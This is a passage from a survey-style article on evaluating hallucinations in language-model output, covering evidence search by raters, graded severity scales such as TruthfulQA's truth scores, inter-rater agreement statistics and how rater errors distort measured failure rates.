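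To test the judge, two postgraduate students checked about 120 claims from ten answers, which took around ten hours. They agreed on whether the source supported the claim in 92.5% of cases. The judge matched their consensus in 87.9% of cases, and SAFE matched it in 81.8%. The gap is about seven claims, so it is modest evidence for reading full texts. In half of the cases that only the judge got right, Fan and colleagues attribute SAFE's error to context missing from its snippets. The rest came from how strictly the judge and SAFE each treated differences in wording.

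### Finding evidence is harder than reading it

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested how well models judge claims separately from how well they find evidence. Their dataset contains 1,913 claims from model answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. When six language models received the passage that settled each claim, they scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each label equal weight. When they had to find the passage among up to ten pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71, and the models that were worst at finding it fell furthest behind.

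People can struggle with the search even in their own field. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports on questions the specialists had proposed. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and full payment depended on passing them. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four fifths of the test claims were unsupported, so rejecting them all would have scored 80%, and the specialists must have accepted many unsupported claims.

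In later rounds, AI agents challenged the existing labels and supplied evidence, and the specialists decided which side had the stronger evidence. After four rounds, accuracy reached 90.9%. The agents became more capable between rounds, so the improvement doesn't reflect human judgment alone. Still, the result suggests that specialists are much better at weighing evidence than at finding it unaided.

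### Queries, dates and places

Most research on how people search to check facts concerns news articles, but a rater who pastes a model's claim into a search box is doing something similar. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments and found that searching made people more likely to believe false articles. In one, participants judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true. The researchers point to "data voids", topics on which search engines return little except unreliable pages.

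The wording of the query seems to be part of the problem. Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, reanalysed 765 queries from the fifth experiment. Compared with people who recognised a false article as false, those who ended up believing it had used more words from its headline, made fewer queries (1.53 on average, against 1.82) and got results from sites with lower ratings for journalistic quality. These are correlations, and people who already doubted an article may have searched differently.

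Other studies are less discouraging. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. In *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023), searching helped students recognise true headlines but made no significant difference for false ones, which 96% had already judged correctly. For model outputs, the risk is probably greatest with misconceptions already in circulation, since there may be no pages that repeat a claim the model invented.

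The date of the search matters because both facts and search results change. Niwa and colleagues found that 46% of their questions, such as whether a headset has a certain app, had answers that could change over time, so they attach a date to every label. Elsweiler and colleagues searched again for the articles from the fifth experiment more than two years later and got results from better-rated sites. They suspect that publishers had removed many false articles and search engines had demoted others. But they used a different search engine and had a language model write the queries, so time may not explain the whole difference. When Aslett and colleagues repeated an experiment three to six months after publication, searching still increased belief in the false articles.

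There is less evidence about how a rater's location affects search results. *Algorithmically Curated Lies* (2024) cites research showing that search engines differed substantially in how many conspiracy-promoting results they returned, and notes a lack of studies comparing Russian disinformation across locations and languages. Location could plausibly affect even simple checks. For example, calling an ambulance is free in Japan, but a rater in the United States who checked this without including "Japan" in the query would probably find pages about American ambulance bills.

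One remedy is to run the search once and give every rater the same results. Niwa and colleagues set the search region to Japan, kept only pages from 1,397 approved domains, and stored up to ten pages per claim. This makes the labels easier to reproduce, but raters can't use a better page that the search missed.

### When a search finds nothing

Failing to find evidence for a claim does not refute it. Niwa and colleagues' annotators could label a claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Of the 1,738 claims they could evaluate, they found evidence for 53.5%, evidence against 14.4%, and too little information to judge 32.2%. If the only labels had been "supported" and "unsupported", 46.5% of the claims would have been "unsupported", more than three times the share that the evidence contradicted.

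The annotators had an average of more than nine pages from approved domains per claim, and only two claims in the dataset had none. Some remained undecided because the pages didn't establish whether the claims were true. Limiting the search to approved domains and excluding PDFs probably left more claims undecided than a search of the open web would have.

When annotators disagreed, "supported" or "refuted" took precedence over "not enough information", even if only one of the three had found evidence. This rule is reasonable because one person may find a page that the other two miss, but it also means that one person's misreading can override two correct labels of "not enough information".

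HalluHard is stricter about failed searches and counts a claim as a hallucination if the judge cannot verify the cited work. This is reasonable when the model was told to give checkable references, but the judge's search can be at fault. The judge rejected a citation to a US appeals court case because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers, which a human annotator found were correct. The same problem probably explains some of VeriScore's rejections of true claims in the audit by Amatya and colleagues.

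LaMDA's handling of one unsupported claim is a sensible middle course. A draft reply said that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró. LaMDA's searches found no evidence of this, and the final reply replaced the claim with a sourced remark about Gascoigne's flower arranging. The lack of evidence was a good reason to leave the claim out, but the case against it rests on the dates, since Miró had been working as an artist for some fifty years when Gascoigne held a first solo exhibition in the 1970s.

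### Stopping early and counting copies

A rater who stops at the first page that confirms a claim will miss any later page that contradicts it. The evidence that raters do this is indirect. In a user study by Elsweiler and colleagues, 40% of participants made only one query before judging a news article. Advising participants to make more queries or read all the results did not significantly improve the quality of the sites in their results. Some automatic checkers stop early by design. BAFE doesn't search the web for a fact once a Wikipedia page supports it.

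For straightforward claims, it may do little harm if raters stop reading search results early. In *VERISCORE* (2024), annotators who checked claims against a list of search results found the first result informative 35.6% of the time and the last only 13.3%. Among the 50 claims that three people labelled, conflicting search results never led to a final label of inconclusive. Results would presumably conflict more often for disputed claims.

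Reading more pages helps only if they are independent. Aslett and colleagues note that low-quality news sites often reuse one another's stories, so several pages can seem to confirm a claim that has a single origin. A rater who counts five such pages as five pieces of evidence will be too confident. SAFE's repeated line about *City of God* is a small example, since five searches gave little more information than one.

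Machine-written pages could make this worse, although none of these studies measured the effect. If a website publishes a claim that a model made up, a rater may later take that page as confirmation. Checking with a chatbot carries a similar risk, because the chatbot may repeat the error. Raters can reduce both risks by tracing a claim to the earliest source they can find, but that takes more time than most of these protocols allow.

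## Rating how badly a text confabulates

Most of the protocols described so far end in a pass or a fail, so a wrong publication date counts the same as an invented court ruling. Splitting a text into atomic facts allows partial credit but still treats all errors as equally bad. Graded ratings are meant to record how bad an error is. Researchers use ordered categories, numerical severity scales and lists of error types.

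### Partly supported replies

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had raters compare chat replies with a short passage supplied for each one. Raters chose among five categories:

- **Entailment:** the reply is "fully supported by the knowledge" in the passage.
- **Partial hallucination:** "part of the response is hallucinated while the rest is entailed".
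- **Hallucination:** the passage does not verify the reply, "even if it is true in the real world".
- **Generic:** the reply is vague and has no factual content, such as "Sounds good".
- **Uncooperative:** the passage supports the reply, but the reply is misleading or does not fit the conversation.

Entailment, partial hallucination and hallucination are ranked from most to least faithful to the passage, and the other two categories are not part of this ranking. Because the ranking measures faithfulness, a personal opinion counts as a hallucination if the passage does not contain it.

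The partial category recovers information that an all-or-nothing rule discards. AIS raters had failed most of the human-written replies in Wizard of Wikipedia. Two linguists working with Dziri and colleagues labelled 200 human-written replies from the same dataset and found unsupported content in 62.0% of them, but only 19.7% were unsupported throughout. They also labelled replies from three models:

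| Replies | Hallucination (%) | Partial hallucination (%) | Either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 |
| CTRL | 31.0 | 5.0 | 36.0 |
| DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 |
| GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 81.2 |

CTRL, a version of GPT-2 trained to keep to the passage, hallucinates more than people if only full hallucinations count, but less if partial ones count equally. If a partial hallucination counts as a fraction w of a full one, the human replies score 19.7 + 42.3w and CTRL scores 31.0 + 5.0w, which are equal when w is about 0.30. One cannot tell from the labels whether w should be above or below that. CTRL's faithfulness also had a drawback, since 42.0% of its replies were uncooperative, mostly because it copied from the passage without adapting the text to the conversation.

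A middle category can also change the reported rate. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* (2026) sorted 1,190 phrases from generated clinical reports and found that 9.0% were hallucinations and 19.7% were "deductions". The rate of unsupported phrases is either 9.0% or 28.7%, depending on whether deductions count as unsupported.

### TruthfulQA's truth scores

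TruthfulQA, the set of 817 questions about common misconceptions that the GopherCite team used, has a more elaborate rating scheme. Its creators, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), did the rating themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer. They gave each answer one of 13 verbal labels, then converted the label to a score from 0 to 1 using a table fixed in advance.

| Label | Truth score | Example |
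|---|---|---|
| True (fact), true (tautology), unknown | 1.0 | "I have no comment" |
| Mostly true | 0.9 | A smashed mirror "will shatter into a million pieces" |
| Qualified truth | 0.8 | The harm from a falling penny depends, the model thinks, on its speed |
| No truth value, subjective | 0.5 | "No", in reply to why veins appear blue |
| Contradiction | 0.49 | Yes, wash chicken before cooking it, but you should not |
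| Sometimes true, qualified lie | 0.2 | Not sure, but people use around 10% of their brain |
| Mixed true/false, mostly untrue | 0.1 | Deep Blue was the first AI to beat a Go professional, by beating Kasparov in 1997 |
| False | 0.0 | Smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck |

Lin and colleagues suggest reading the score as the probability that the statement is true. This reading works poorly for "I have no comment", which scores 1.0 because it asserts nothing false. The same reply scores only 0.1 on a separate informativeness scale if the question had an answer.

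In the main results, any answer scoring at least 0.5 counts as truthful, so two raters who disagree over "true" and "mostly true" still produce the same result. But the cut-off also separates a contradiction, which scores 0.49, from an answer with no truth value, which scores 0.5.

The cut-off considerably changes how models compare. GPT-3, prompted to answer only when certain, gave 58.1% truthful answers, and the tiny model UnifiedQA-60M gave 58.0%, but their mean truth scores were 0.586 and 0.408. Given UnifiedQA's low mean, at least three in ten of its passing answers must have scored exactly 0.5, which means they were subjective or had no truth value. GPT-3 with a chat-style prompt had a higher mean (0.467) than UnifiedQA but a lower share of truthful answers (47.5%), so which of the two ranks higher depends on the measure.

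### Numerical severity scales

Other researchers rate severity directly. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, uses a scale from 0 to 4 in half-point steps:

- **0:** correct.
- **0.5–1:** imprecise, but the gist survives.
- **1.5–2:** a moderate factual error.
- **2.5–3:** "substantial errors that mislead a typical reader".
- **3.5–4:** fabrication, defined as "confident assertion of invented information".

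The lower levels of the scale are defined by how far the answer is from the truth, a higher one by its effect on a reader, and the top one by how the model presents it. An answer can be far from the truth without being confident, and the scale gives no rule for rating such an answer. Wang reports that fabrications made up none of the mildest errors and 39% of the most severe, but this result follows partly from the definitions, because raters had instructions to reserve the top of the scale for fabrication.

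*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) applies a shorter scale that Rawte and colleagues proposed in 2023. A "mild" error adds questionable superficial details to correct information, a "moderate" one states false but plausible facts, and an "alarming" one is fundamentally distorted or completely fabricated. This scale has a similar problem, because a claim that is completely fabricated but plausible fits both "moderate" and "alarming". A single author applied it, so there is no evidence of how often two people would choose the same level.

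### Contradicting the source or going beyond it

Typed ratings record the kind of error but don't rank its severity. In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) applied the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors to chatbots that draw on a knowledge graph, a collection of facts each stored as two entities and the relation between them. The claim that Jay Roach directed *Titanic* is an extrinsic error if the relevant part of the graph does not contain it. If the graph records that Becca Fitzpatrick wrote *Crescendo*, a reply that *Crescendo* wrote Becca Fitzpatrick is an intrinsic error, because it misstates a recorded fact.

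Three annotators judged each of 1,500 replies from a GPT-2 model. Depending on how the model chose its words, 17.7–28.3% of replies had only extrinsic errors, 2.0–7.0% had only intrinsic ones, and 1.7–5.0% had both. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.72 across the annotation questions, similar to the AIS figures for attribution.

Distinguishing extrinsic additions from intrinsic errors helps developers, because a model that keeps adding outside material needs a different remedy from one that garbles the facts it receives. But neither type is worse by definition. An extrinsic addition may be true and harmless or a dangerous invention, and swapping two names in a medical record is an intrinsic error that could do a lot of damage.

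Some typologies classify errors by what provoked them. In *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar sorted confabulated replies from Llama 3.1 8B into eight categories, including "false presupposition", "authority appeal" and "demand for precision". These categories describe how the prompt misleads the model more than what is wrong with the reply, so raters need to see the prompt to apply them.

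### Share, confidence and harm

One rater may score "severity" by how much of a text is false, and another by how firmly the text asserts the false claims. Annotators for *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, label a cautious answer "no hallucination". They give the same label to an otherwise acceptable answer that is partially inaccurate, but also write down the inaccurate words. Dziri and colleagues' scheme instead counts a partly unsupported reply as a partial hallucination, however cautiously the model words it.

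Many researchers seem to think the definition of hallucination should include confidence, but they leave confidence out of their measurements. Kim and colleagues checked papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. All but one said that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, though only four said their own work had done so.

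The clearest example of a scale that measures confidence comes from research on models that read images. For *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) built 800 synthetic images that lack what the question asks about, such as a badge with an unreadable name or a clock that shows no valid time. Each image comes with five prompts that range from a neutral request to a coercive demand. GPT-4o-mini rates each response from 1 to 5.

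| Level | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses, or reports that the target is missing | "the name is unreadable" |
| 2 | Reports other visible content | Reads the word "POLICE" on the badge |
| 3 | Makes a hedged or indirect claim | "maybe it says John" |
| 4 | Makes a specific claim with little detail | "the name is Smith" |
| 5 | Adds several invented details | "JORDAN written in white capital letters" |

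The judge receives the prompt and the response but not the image, and it assumes that the target is missing. Responses that give the name as John, Smith or Jordan are equally unsupported, but they score 3, 4 and 5 respectively because the scale measures how far the model commits to an answer. The Jordan response would still score 5 if the badge did show JORDAN in white capitals. The scores therefore depend on every image lacking its target, but an automated audit with strict criteria passed only 717 of the 800 images.

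*Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of this work, was more explicit about which ratings came from people and which from a model. People decided whether a response was a hallucination, and GPT-4o-mini was used only to score its "specificity" and "confidence".

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that most categories describe how a text relates to a reference and leave out how it affects the reader. Confidence is worth measuring because a reader may notice and discount a hedged error but act on a confident one, even though both get the same label.

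Acting on an error can still be harmless, so some medical researchers grade the possible consequences instead. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which contained something invented, such as a bracket system that does not exist. They sorted the errors into three tiers:

- **Clinical:** the error "could alter a treatment decision", as an invented treatment protocol might.
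- **Operational:** it could waste time or money, for instance on a search for a device that does not exist.
- **Epistemic:** it makes the answer harder to verify but leaves the recommendation unchanged. An untraceable citation belongs here.

Of the 500 responses, 89.8% contained at least one hallucination, but only 13.0% had one in the clinical tier. The models also differed less in their clinical rates, which ranged from 10% to 16%, than in their overall rates, which ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3. Llama gave 10.8 citations per response, almost half of them untraceable, while Claude gave 3.0, of which 15.8% were untraceable, so the overall ranking largely reflected how the models cited. The study had only a 56% chance of detecting a difference as small as the six points it observed in the clinical rate, so the smaller gap does not show that the models are equally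 safe.

The researchers defined the tiers themselves, and no clinician acted on any of the advice. Across the six boundaries they tried for the clinical tier, the overall rate was 2.1 to 7.9 times the clinical rate. The harm scale also depended on confidence, since an invented protocol counted only if the response expressed no doubt. Dropping that condition raised the clinical rate from 13.0% to 14.4%.

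### One invented dose and five wrong dates

In a hypothetical example, two answers make ten claims each. The first, about a medicine, gets nine claims right but confidently gives a dose that the model made up. The second, about old television programmes, gives five wrong dates, each introduced with "probably".

| What the scale measures | Answer with the dose | Answer with the dates | Which is worse? |
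|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered category | partly hallucinated | partly hallucinated | tie |
| Share of false claims | 10% | 50% | dates |
| Confidence of the firmest false claim (1–5) | 4 | 3 | dose |
| Possible harm | could injure a patient | negligible | dose |

Even when raters agree to measure harm, which answer ranks as worse can depend on how their ratings are combined. Suppose two answers make ten claims each, and one gets a dose wrong while the other gets five dates wrong. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, raters give the dose a 4 and each date a 1. The answer with the wrong dates is worse by total severity (5 against 4) and by average severity per claim (0.5 against 0.4). The answer with the wrong dose is worse by average severity per error and by most severe error (4 against 1 on both).

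The totals also depend on the numbers attached to the levels. A severity scale is usually ordinal, so level 4 is worse than level 3, but the scale doesn't establish by how much. The researcher could call the levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 without changing their order or any rater's choices. The totals would then be 10 and 5, and the answer with the dose would now be worse. Adding or averaging the scores assumes that the gaps between levels are real quantities, but they may only reflect how someone numbered the levels.

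A mean score can also describe a kind of response that rarely occurs. On the scale for image-reading models, a mean of 3 could come from a model that always makes hedged guesses, or from one that refuses half the time and invents elaborate details the other half. *HALAS* (2026) found a pattern similar to the second in speech transcription. GPT-4o mini graded words that transcription systems had invented as minor, moderate or severe. Moderate was the rarest level for every system, so a mean near the middle would wrongly suggest that moderate errors were typical.

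*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) concluded that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but a hospital would also want to know about the worst ones. Publishing the number of ratings at each level shows how often errors were rated severe and lets readers apply their own weights.

### Agreement on graded ratings

Studies of graded ratings often report an intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than between raters. It can be calculated for a single rater or for the average of several. Česnik and colleagues at the University of Ljubljana had three cognitive science students label the presence and type of confabulation in 608 replies. The ICC was 0.605 for a single rater and 0.821 for the average of all three.

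The higher figure does not mean that the students agreed more than the lower one suggests. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) = (3 × 0.605) / (1 + 2 × 0.605) ≈ 0.821

Averaging cancels some of each rater's quirks, and the average of ten equally inconsistent raters would reach about 0.94. The single-rater figure applies when only one person labels each item. Wang reports similar figures for the 0–4 severity scale: 0.66 for one rater and 0.85 for the average of three.

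Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) tested whether ranking is more reliable than rating in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. Crowdworkers judged four models' summaries of 100 articles from each of two news datasets. Some rated each summary's factual consistency on a 1-to-5 Likert scale. Others used best-worst scaling, picking the most and least consistent of the four summaries.

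As Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) point out in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, those two choices settle five of the six possible pairs. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D, leaving only B against C undecided.

Tang and colleagues also tried a 10-point scale and a version of best-worst scaling in which workers rated the gap between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale. They used alpha to measure agreement on individual summaries. To measure agreement on the models' overall scores, they split the annotations into two groups and correlated the results. This correlation is only a rough guide because there were just four models.

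| Method | Alpha, CNN/DailyMail | Split-half, CNN/DailyMail | Alpha, XSum | Split-half, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert, 5 points | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Likert, 10 points | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst with gap rating | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

On CNN/DailyMail, most summaries were fairly accurate, and crowdworkers gave many of them a 4 or 5. The four models' average ratings differed by only 0.16 points. When workers rated the summaries again a week later, their ratings changed by 0.92 points on average, which helps explain why the scale could barely separate the models. Workers also used different parts of the scale. Best-worst scaling forced them to choose between similar summaries. On XSum, where quality varied more, ratings worked about as well as rankings.

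Even the best alpha, 0.31, is low, so these labels are weak evidence about any single summary. Best-worst scaling also produces only relative results. Raters must pick a best and a worst summary from each set of four, even if all four are perfect or all four are bad, so the method can rank models but cannot show whether any of them is good enough to use.

Raters agree much better when someone has already established the facts. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators used verified answers and evidence to separate hallucinations from hesitantly worded errors, and kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* (2026), a study of advice on bone stress injuries, reviewers agreed less on harm than on any other quality they rated, probably because harm depends on the patient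 and on clinical judgement.

### When finer grades are worth the trouble

The main objection to grading is that raters cannot make the required distinctions consistently. Allaf and Ozcan each rated 53 responses with unsourced numbers as "incorrect", "acceptable but unsourced" or "indeterminate". They agreed on which were incorrect but disagreed on five of the others. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* (2026) used a yes/no label for harm. Its argument, which is sound for a safety filter, was that severity levels would add subjectivity without changing what happens next, since any flagged answer could go to a human reviewer.

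A yes/no label is less useful when the purpose is to compare models or decide what to fix. It would have hidden the difference between 89.8% and 13.0% in the orthodontic study. Grading may also be closer to how people judge errors. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), an overall graded score from a model matched human judgements better than claim-by-claim checking did. The paper suggests that people judge severity by a general impression, though a score that matches this impression is not evidence that the impression is right.

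Adding levels to a scale does not necessarily make it more informative. Wang ranked the models by how quickly their errors became rarer as severity increased. When Wang merged the severity scale's nine points into five, the new ranking barely correlated with the original (0.16). Wang concludes that researchers must use all nine points. A less favourable reading is that a ranking which depends on half-point differences is fragile, especially when the ICC for single raters is only 0.66.

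Researchers can merge grades later, but they cannot recover grades from a yes/no label. Merging loses detail, however. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a study in African primary healthcare, collected separate ratings for major and minor safety concerns but combined them for reporting, so the combined figure does not show how many concerns were major.

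## How far raters agree and what studies report

Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed 64 human evaluations to show how often researchers measured and published rater agreement, and what other information they left out.

### What 64 evaluations reported

The survey team searched 12,418 papers published between 2019 and 2024 at seven conferences and in two journals on language processing. Of these, 731 mentioned both hallucination (or confabulation) and human evaluation. The team ranked the 731 by how often the terms appeared, read the top 150, and kept those in which people had checked text specifically for hallucinations. After dropping six that reused older labels, they had 61 papers containing 64 evaluations. This ranking favours papers that discuss human evaluation at length, so reporting in the papers left out may well be worse.

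Raters checked text against external knowledge in only seven papers, and in 11 it was unclear what evidence they had used. In most of the others, they compared the output with the input text, which is natural for summaries, the task in 31 evaluations. The published studies therefore mostly measure faithfulness to the input rather than factuality. Raters chose among categories in 28 evaluations, used Likert scales in 14 and marked spans of text in 12.

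Researchers reported no agreement figure for 27 of the 64 evaluations. Of the other 37, the survey classed agreement as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in only two. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers with poor agreement chose not to report it. If so, the published figures make raters look more consistent than they are.

Only 22 evaluations described any quality assurance, most often a pilot study, and only six included examples in their guidelines. The survey looked for ten key details, such as the definition of hallucination, the number of raters and their pay. Eight evaluations gave all ten, and 14 gave fewer than half. Even at venues whose mandatory checklist asks for the full instructions to raters, 14 of 47 papers did not provide guidelines. The survey has a similar gap, since its authors did not measure how far they agreed when coding the papers, although two of them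 rechecked every entry.

### Ambiguity and error

In their survey, Schmidtová and colleagues warn against treating low agreement as proof of careless work. If raters had proper training and a pilot round, their disagreement may reflect ambiguous text, unstated assumptions or difficult items. They ask reviewers not to reject papers for low agreement alone, since such rejections encourage researchers to hide it.

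Some benchmark items really do have no clear answer. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, took 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks in which the task is to decide whether a document supports a statement. Language models picked out 344 suspicious items, and two of the researchers examined each one. They initially agreed on only 52.4% of them. After a second look at many of the disputed items, they classed 159 as ambiguous:

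| Source of ambiguity | Share of the 159 (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or indirect evidence | 37.7 | The document omits a person's full name, which the statement gives |
| Wording with several readings | 29.6 | A key term changes meaning with context |
| Outside knowledge | 20.1 | The rater must know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United |
| Numerical precision | 10.1 | The document gives 1000.3 and the statement 1000 |
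| Other | 2.5 | |

Professional fact-checkers have similar difficulty agreeing. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience judged claims from chatbots' answers about political news. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.39, compared with 0.83 when experts classified the type of source an answer cited. The fact-checkers mostly agreed about the facts but differed over how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably disagree about how many states would be enough. The low alpha is also compatible with agreement on most claims. About a fifth of the test claims were unsupported, and at that proportion an alpha of 0.39 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 80%.

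Raters also make mistakes that ambiguity cannot explain. In the study by Huang and colleagues, unaided specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. The researchers had deliberately introduced an error into most of these claims, so most of the failures were plain mistakes. Hidden test items can therefore separate mistakes from ambiguity, which an agreement figure cannot do.

### What sways raters

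Raters may also respond to features of a text unrelated to its accuracy. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three academics evaluate answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat to 23 questions over three rounds. Two other researchers assessed the same answers, then read the evaluators' scores and comments. They concluded that the evaluators associated longer answers and more citations with credibility, often without considering whether the citations were relevant.

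One DeepSeek answer had 48 missing links, yet its average score was close to the maximum of 5. Only one evaluator noted that some references were unavailable, and that evaluator called the two available ones credible. Another question referred to a UNESCO charter that does not exist. Gemini correctly pointed this out, but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field. The researchers considered this part speculative and misleading, but no evaluator objected to it.

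The evaluators also interpreted relevance differently. Two of them complained that an answer about a train journey contained no timetable, but one gave it the lowest score and the other a middling one. The third gave it the highest score without comment.

With only three evaluators, all from one institution, the evidence is suggestive at best. Nobody rated the same answer with and without its references, so the study cannot show that the references caused the high scores. Oliveira and colleagues also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people trusted answers more when the wording expressed certainty, and trusted longer answers more even when they were less accurate. The Search Arena votes fit this pattern, since irrelevant citations were associated with wins almost as strongly as supporting ones.

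A model's argument can sway raters too, and here there is evidence from claims with known answers. After the specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues had labelled claims alone, they saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons and could revise their labels. The published percentages for the first of these rounds correspond to the following counts for the 143 hidden test claims:

| Specialist at first | AI agent | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
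|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted 80% of the agent's valid corrections and kept their right answers in 83% of the cases where the agent disputed them. But they fixed none of the 16 mistakes that both they and the agent had made. Lay raters might be easier to mislead.

### Rater errors matter more as models improve

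Even a small rate of rater error can distort the score of a good model. Suppose that sources support 95% of a model's claims. Raters wrongly reject 5% of the supported claims and wrongly accept 10% of the unsupported ones. The measured failure rate is then:

(0.95 × 0.05) + (0.05 × 0.90) = 0.0475 + 0.045 = 9.25%

The true rate is 5%, so the raters have almost doubled it. More than half of the claims they reject are in fact supported. The same raters would do little damage to the score of a much worse model:

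| True failure rate (%) | Measured failure rate (%) | Share of rejected claims that are supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39.0 | 8 |
| 20 | 22.0 | 18 |
| 5 | 9.25 | 51 |
| 1 | 5.85 | 85 |

As a model improves, raters have more supported claims to reject by mistake and fewer unsupported ones to catch. The measured failure rate cannot fall below 5%, the rate at which raters wrongly reject supported claims, however good the model becomes. This also distorts comparisons between models. A model with a true failure rate of 1% fails one-fifth as often as a model with a rate of 5%, but the raters' figures of 5.85% and 9.25% make the difference look modest.

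These error rates are probably too low for difficult material. In *Where Did That Come From?* (Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025), research students checking summaries without assistance had a balanced accuracy of 77.9%, which is the average of the share of supported items they accepted and the share of unsupported items they rejected. If both shares were 78%, a model with a true failure rate of 5% would appear to fail about 25% of the time.

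A majority vote helps if raters make their mistakes independently. With three independent raters per claim and the original error rates, the majority would wrongly reject 0.7% of supported claims and accept 2.8% of unsupported ones. The measured failure rate would be 5.5%, close to the true rate. But if a confident tone or a long list of references misleads all three raters, they will agree on the wrong answer.

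### Training, piloting and adjudication

Piloting can show researchers which instructions raters misunderstand. Wilde and colleagues drafted guidelines from interviews with senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals, had other experts try them out, and revised them where the experts disagreed. For classifying sources, alpha rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after the revision. A new group of experts then reached 0.83, so the improvement did not depend on having helped develop the guidelines.

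After a similar process, agreement on claims was 0.39. Better instructions can settle what counts as a think tank, but it is harder to write a rule for how many states count as "most states". In such cases, Wilde and colleagues had a senior expert decide the final label. This procedure, called adjudication, gives each item one usable label, but the item is still ambiguous, so the original labels are worth publishing too.

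Long sources need extra care because raters can easily miss a relevant passage. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIVIA+, a benchmark whose source texts average 9,300 characters and run to 94,000. Each answer has up to six human labels.

Raters can also review a proposed verdict and its evidence instead of starting from scratch. The specialists working with Huang and colleagues eventually reached 90.9% accuracy this way. The initial labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time and the three review rounds took 34.5%, partly because they had fewer disputed claims to examine each time. The whole benchmark of 944 claims still took more than 400 hours of expert work.

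### Pointing raters to the relevant sentences

Raters spend much of their time finding the right part of the source. Ernst and colleagues tested whether highlighting would help. Four students checked 76 sentences from summaries of interviews and meetings. For each document, one student worked with plain text, while another could click a summary sentence to highlight the related source sentences. All four could search for keywords.

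The highlights marked source text for unsupported summary sentences as well as supported ones. If a summary said the mayor had announced a climate initiative, the highlight might mark a sentence in which the mayor denied it, or one in which the prime minister announced it. If the source contained nothing similar, the highlight could mark where a reader would expect to find the information.

| Highlights | Seconds per sentence, without → with | Balanced accuracy (%), without → with |
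|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | 108 → 76 | 77.9 → 82.1 |
| Chosen by Gemini 2.0 | 118 → 86 | 77 → 68 |

Highlights chosen by people cut annotation time by 30%. Annotators also judged about three more sentences correctly, a gain that could be due to chance. Gemini's highlights saved nearly as much time, but accuracy fell by nine points in a small test with two annotators and 14 documents. The annotators found these highlights less focused, often spanning several paragraphs. Radevski and colleagues saw a similar drop in accuracy when a small untrained model chose the highlights.

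The 30% saving also excludes the work of making the highlights. The trained crowdworkers who chose them could see explanations of the errors that earlier annotators had found in the summaries. A team checking new text would not have those explanations, because no one would have found the errors yet. A model would usually have to choose the highlights instead, and the experiment suggests that raters may then work faster but less accurately.

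### Model judges and how researchers validate them

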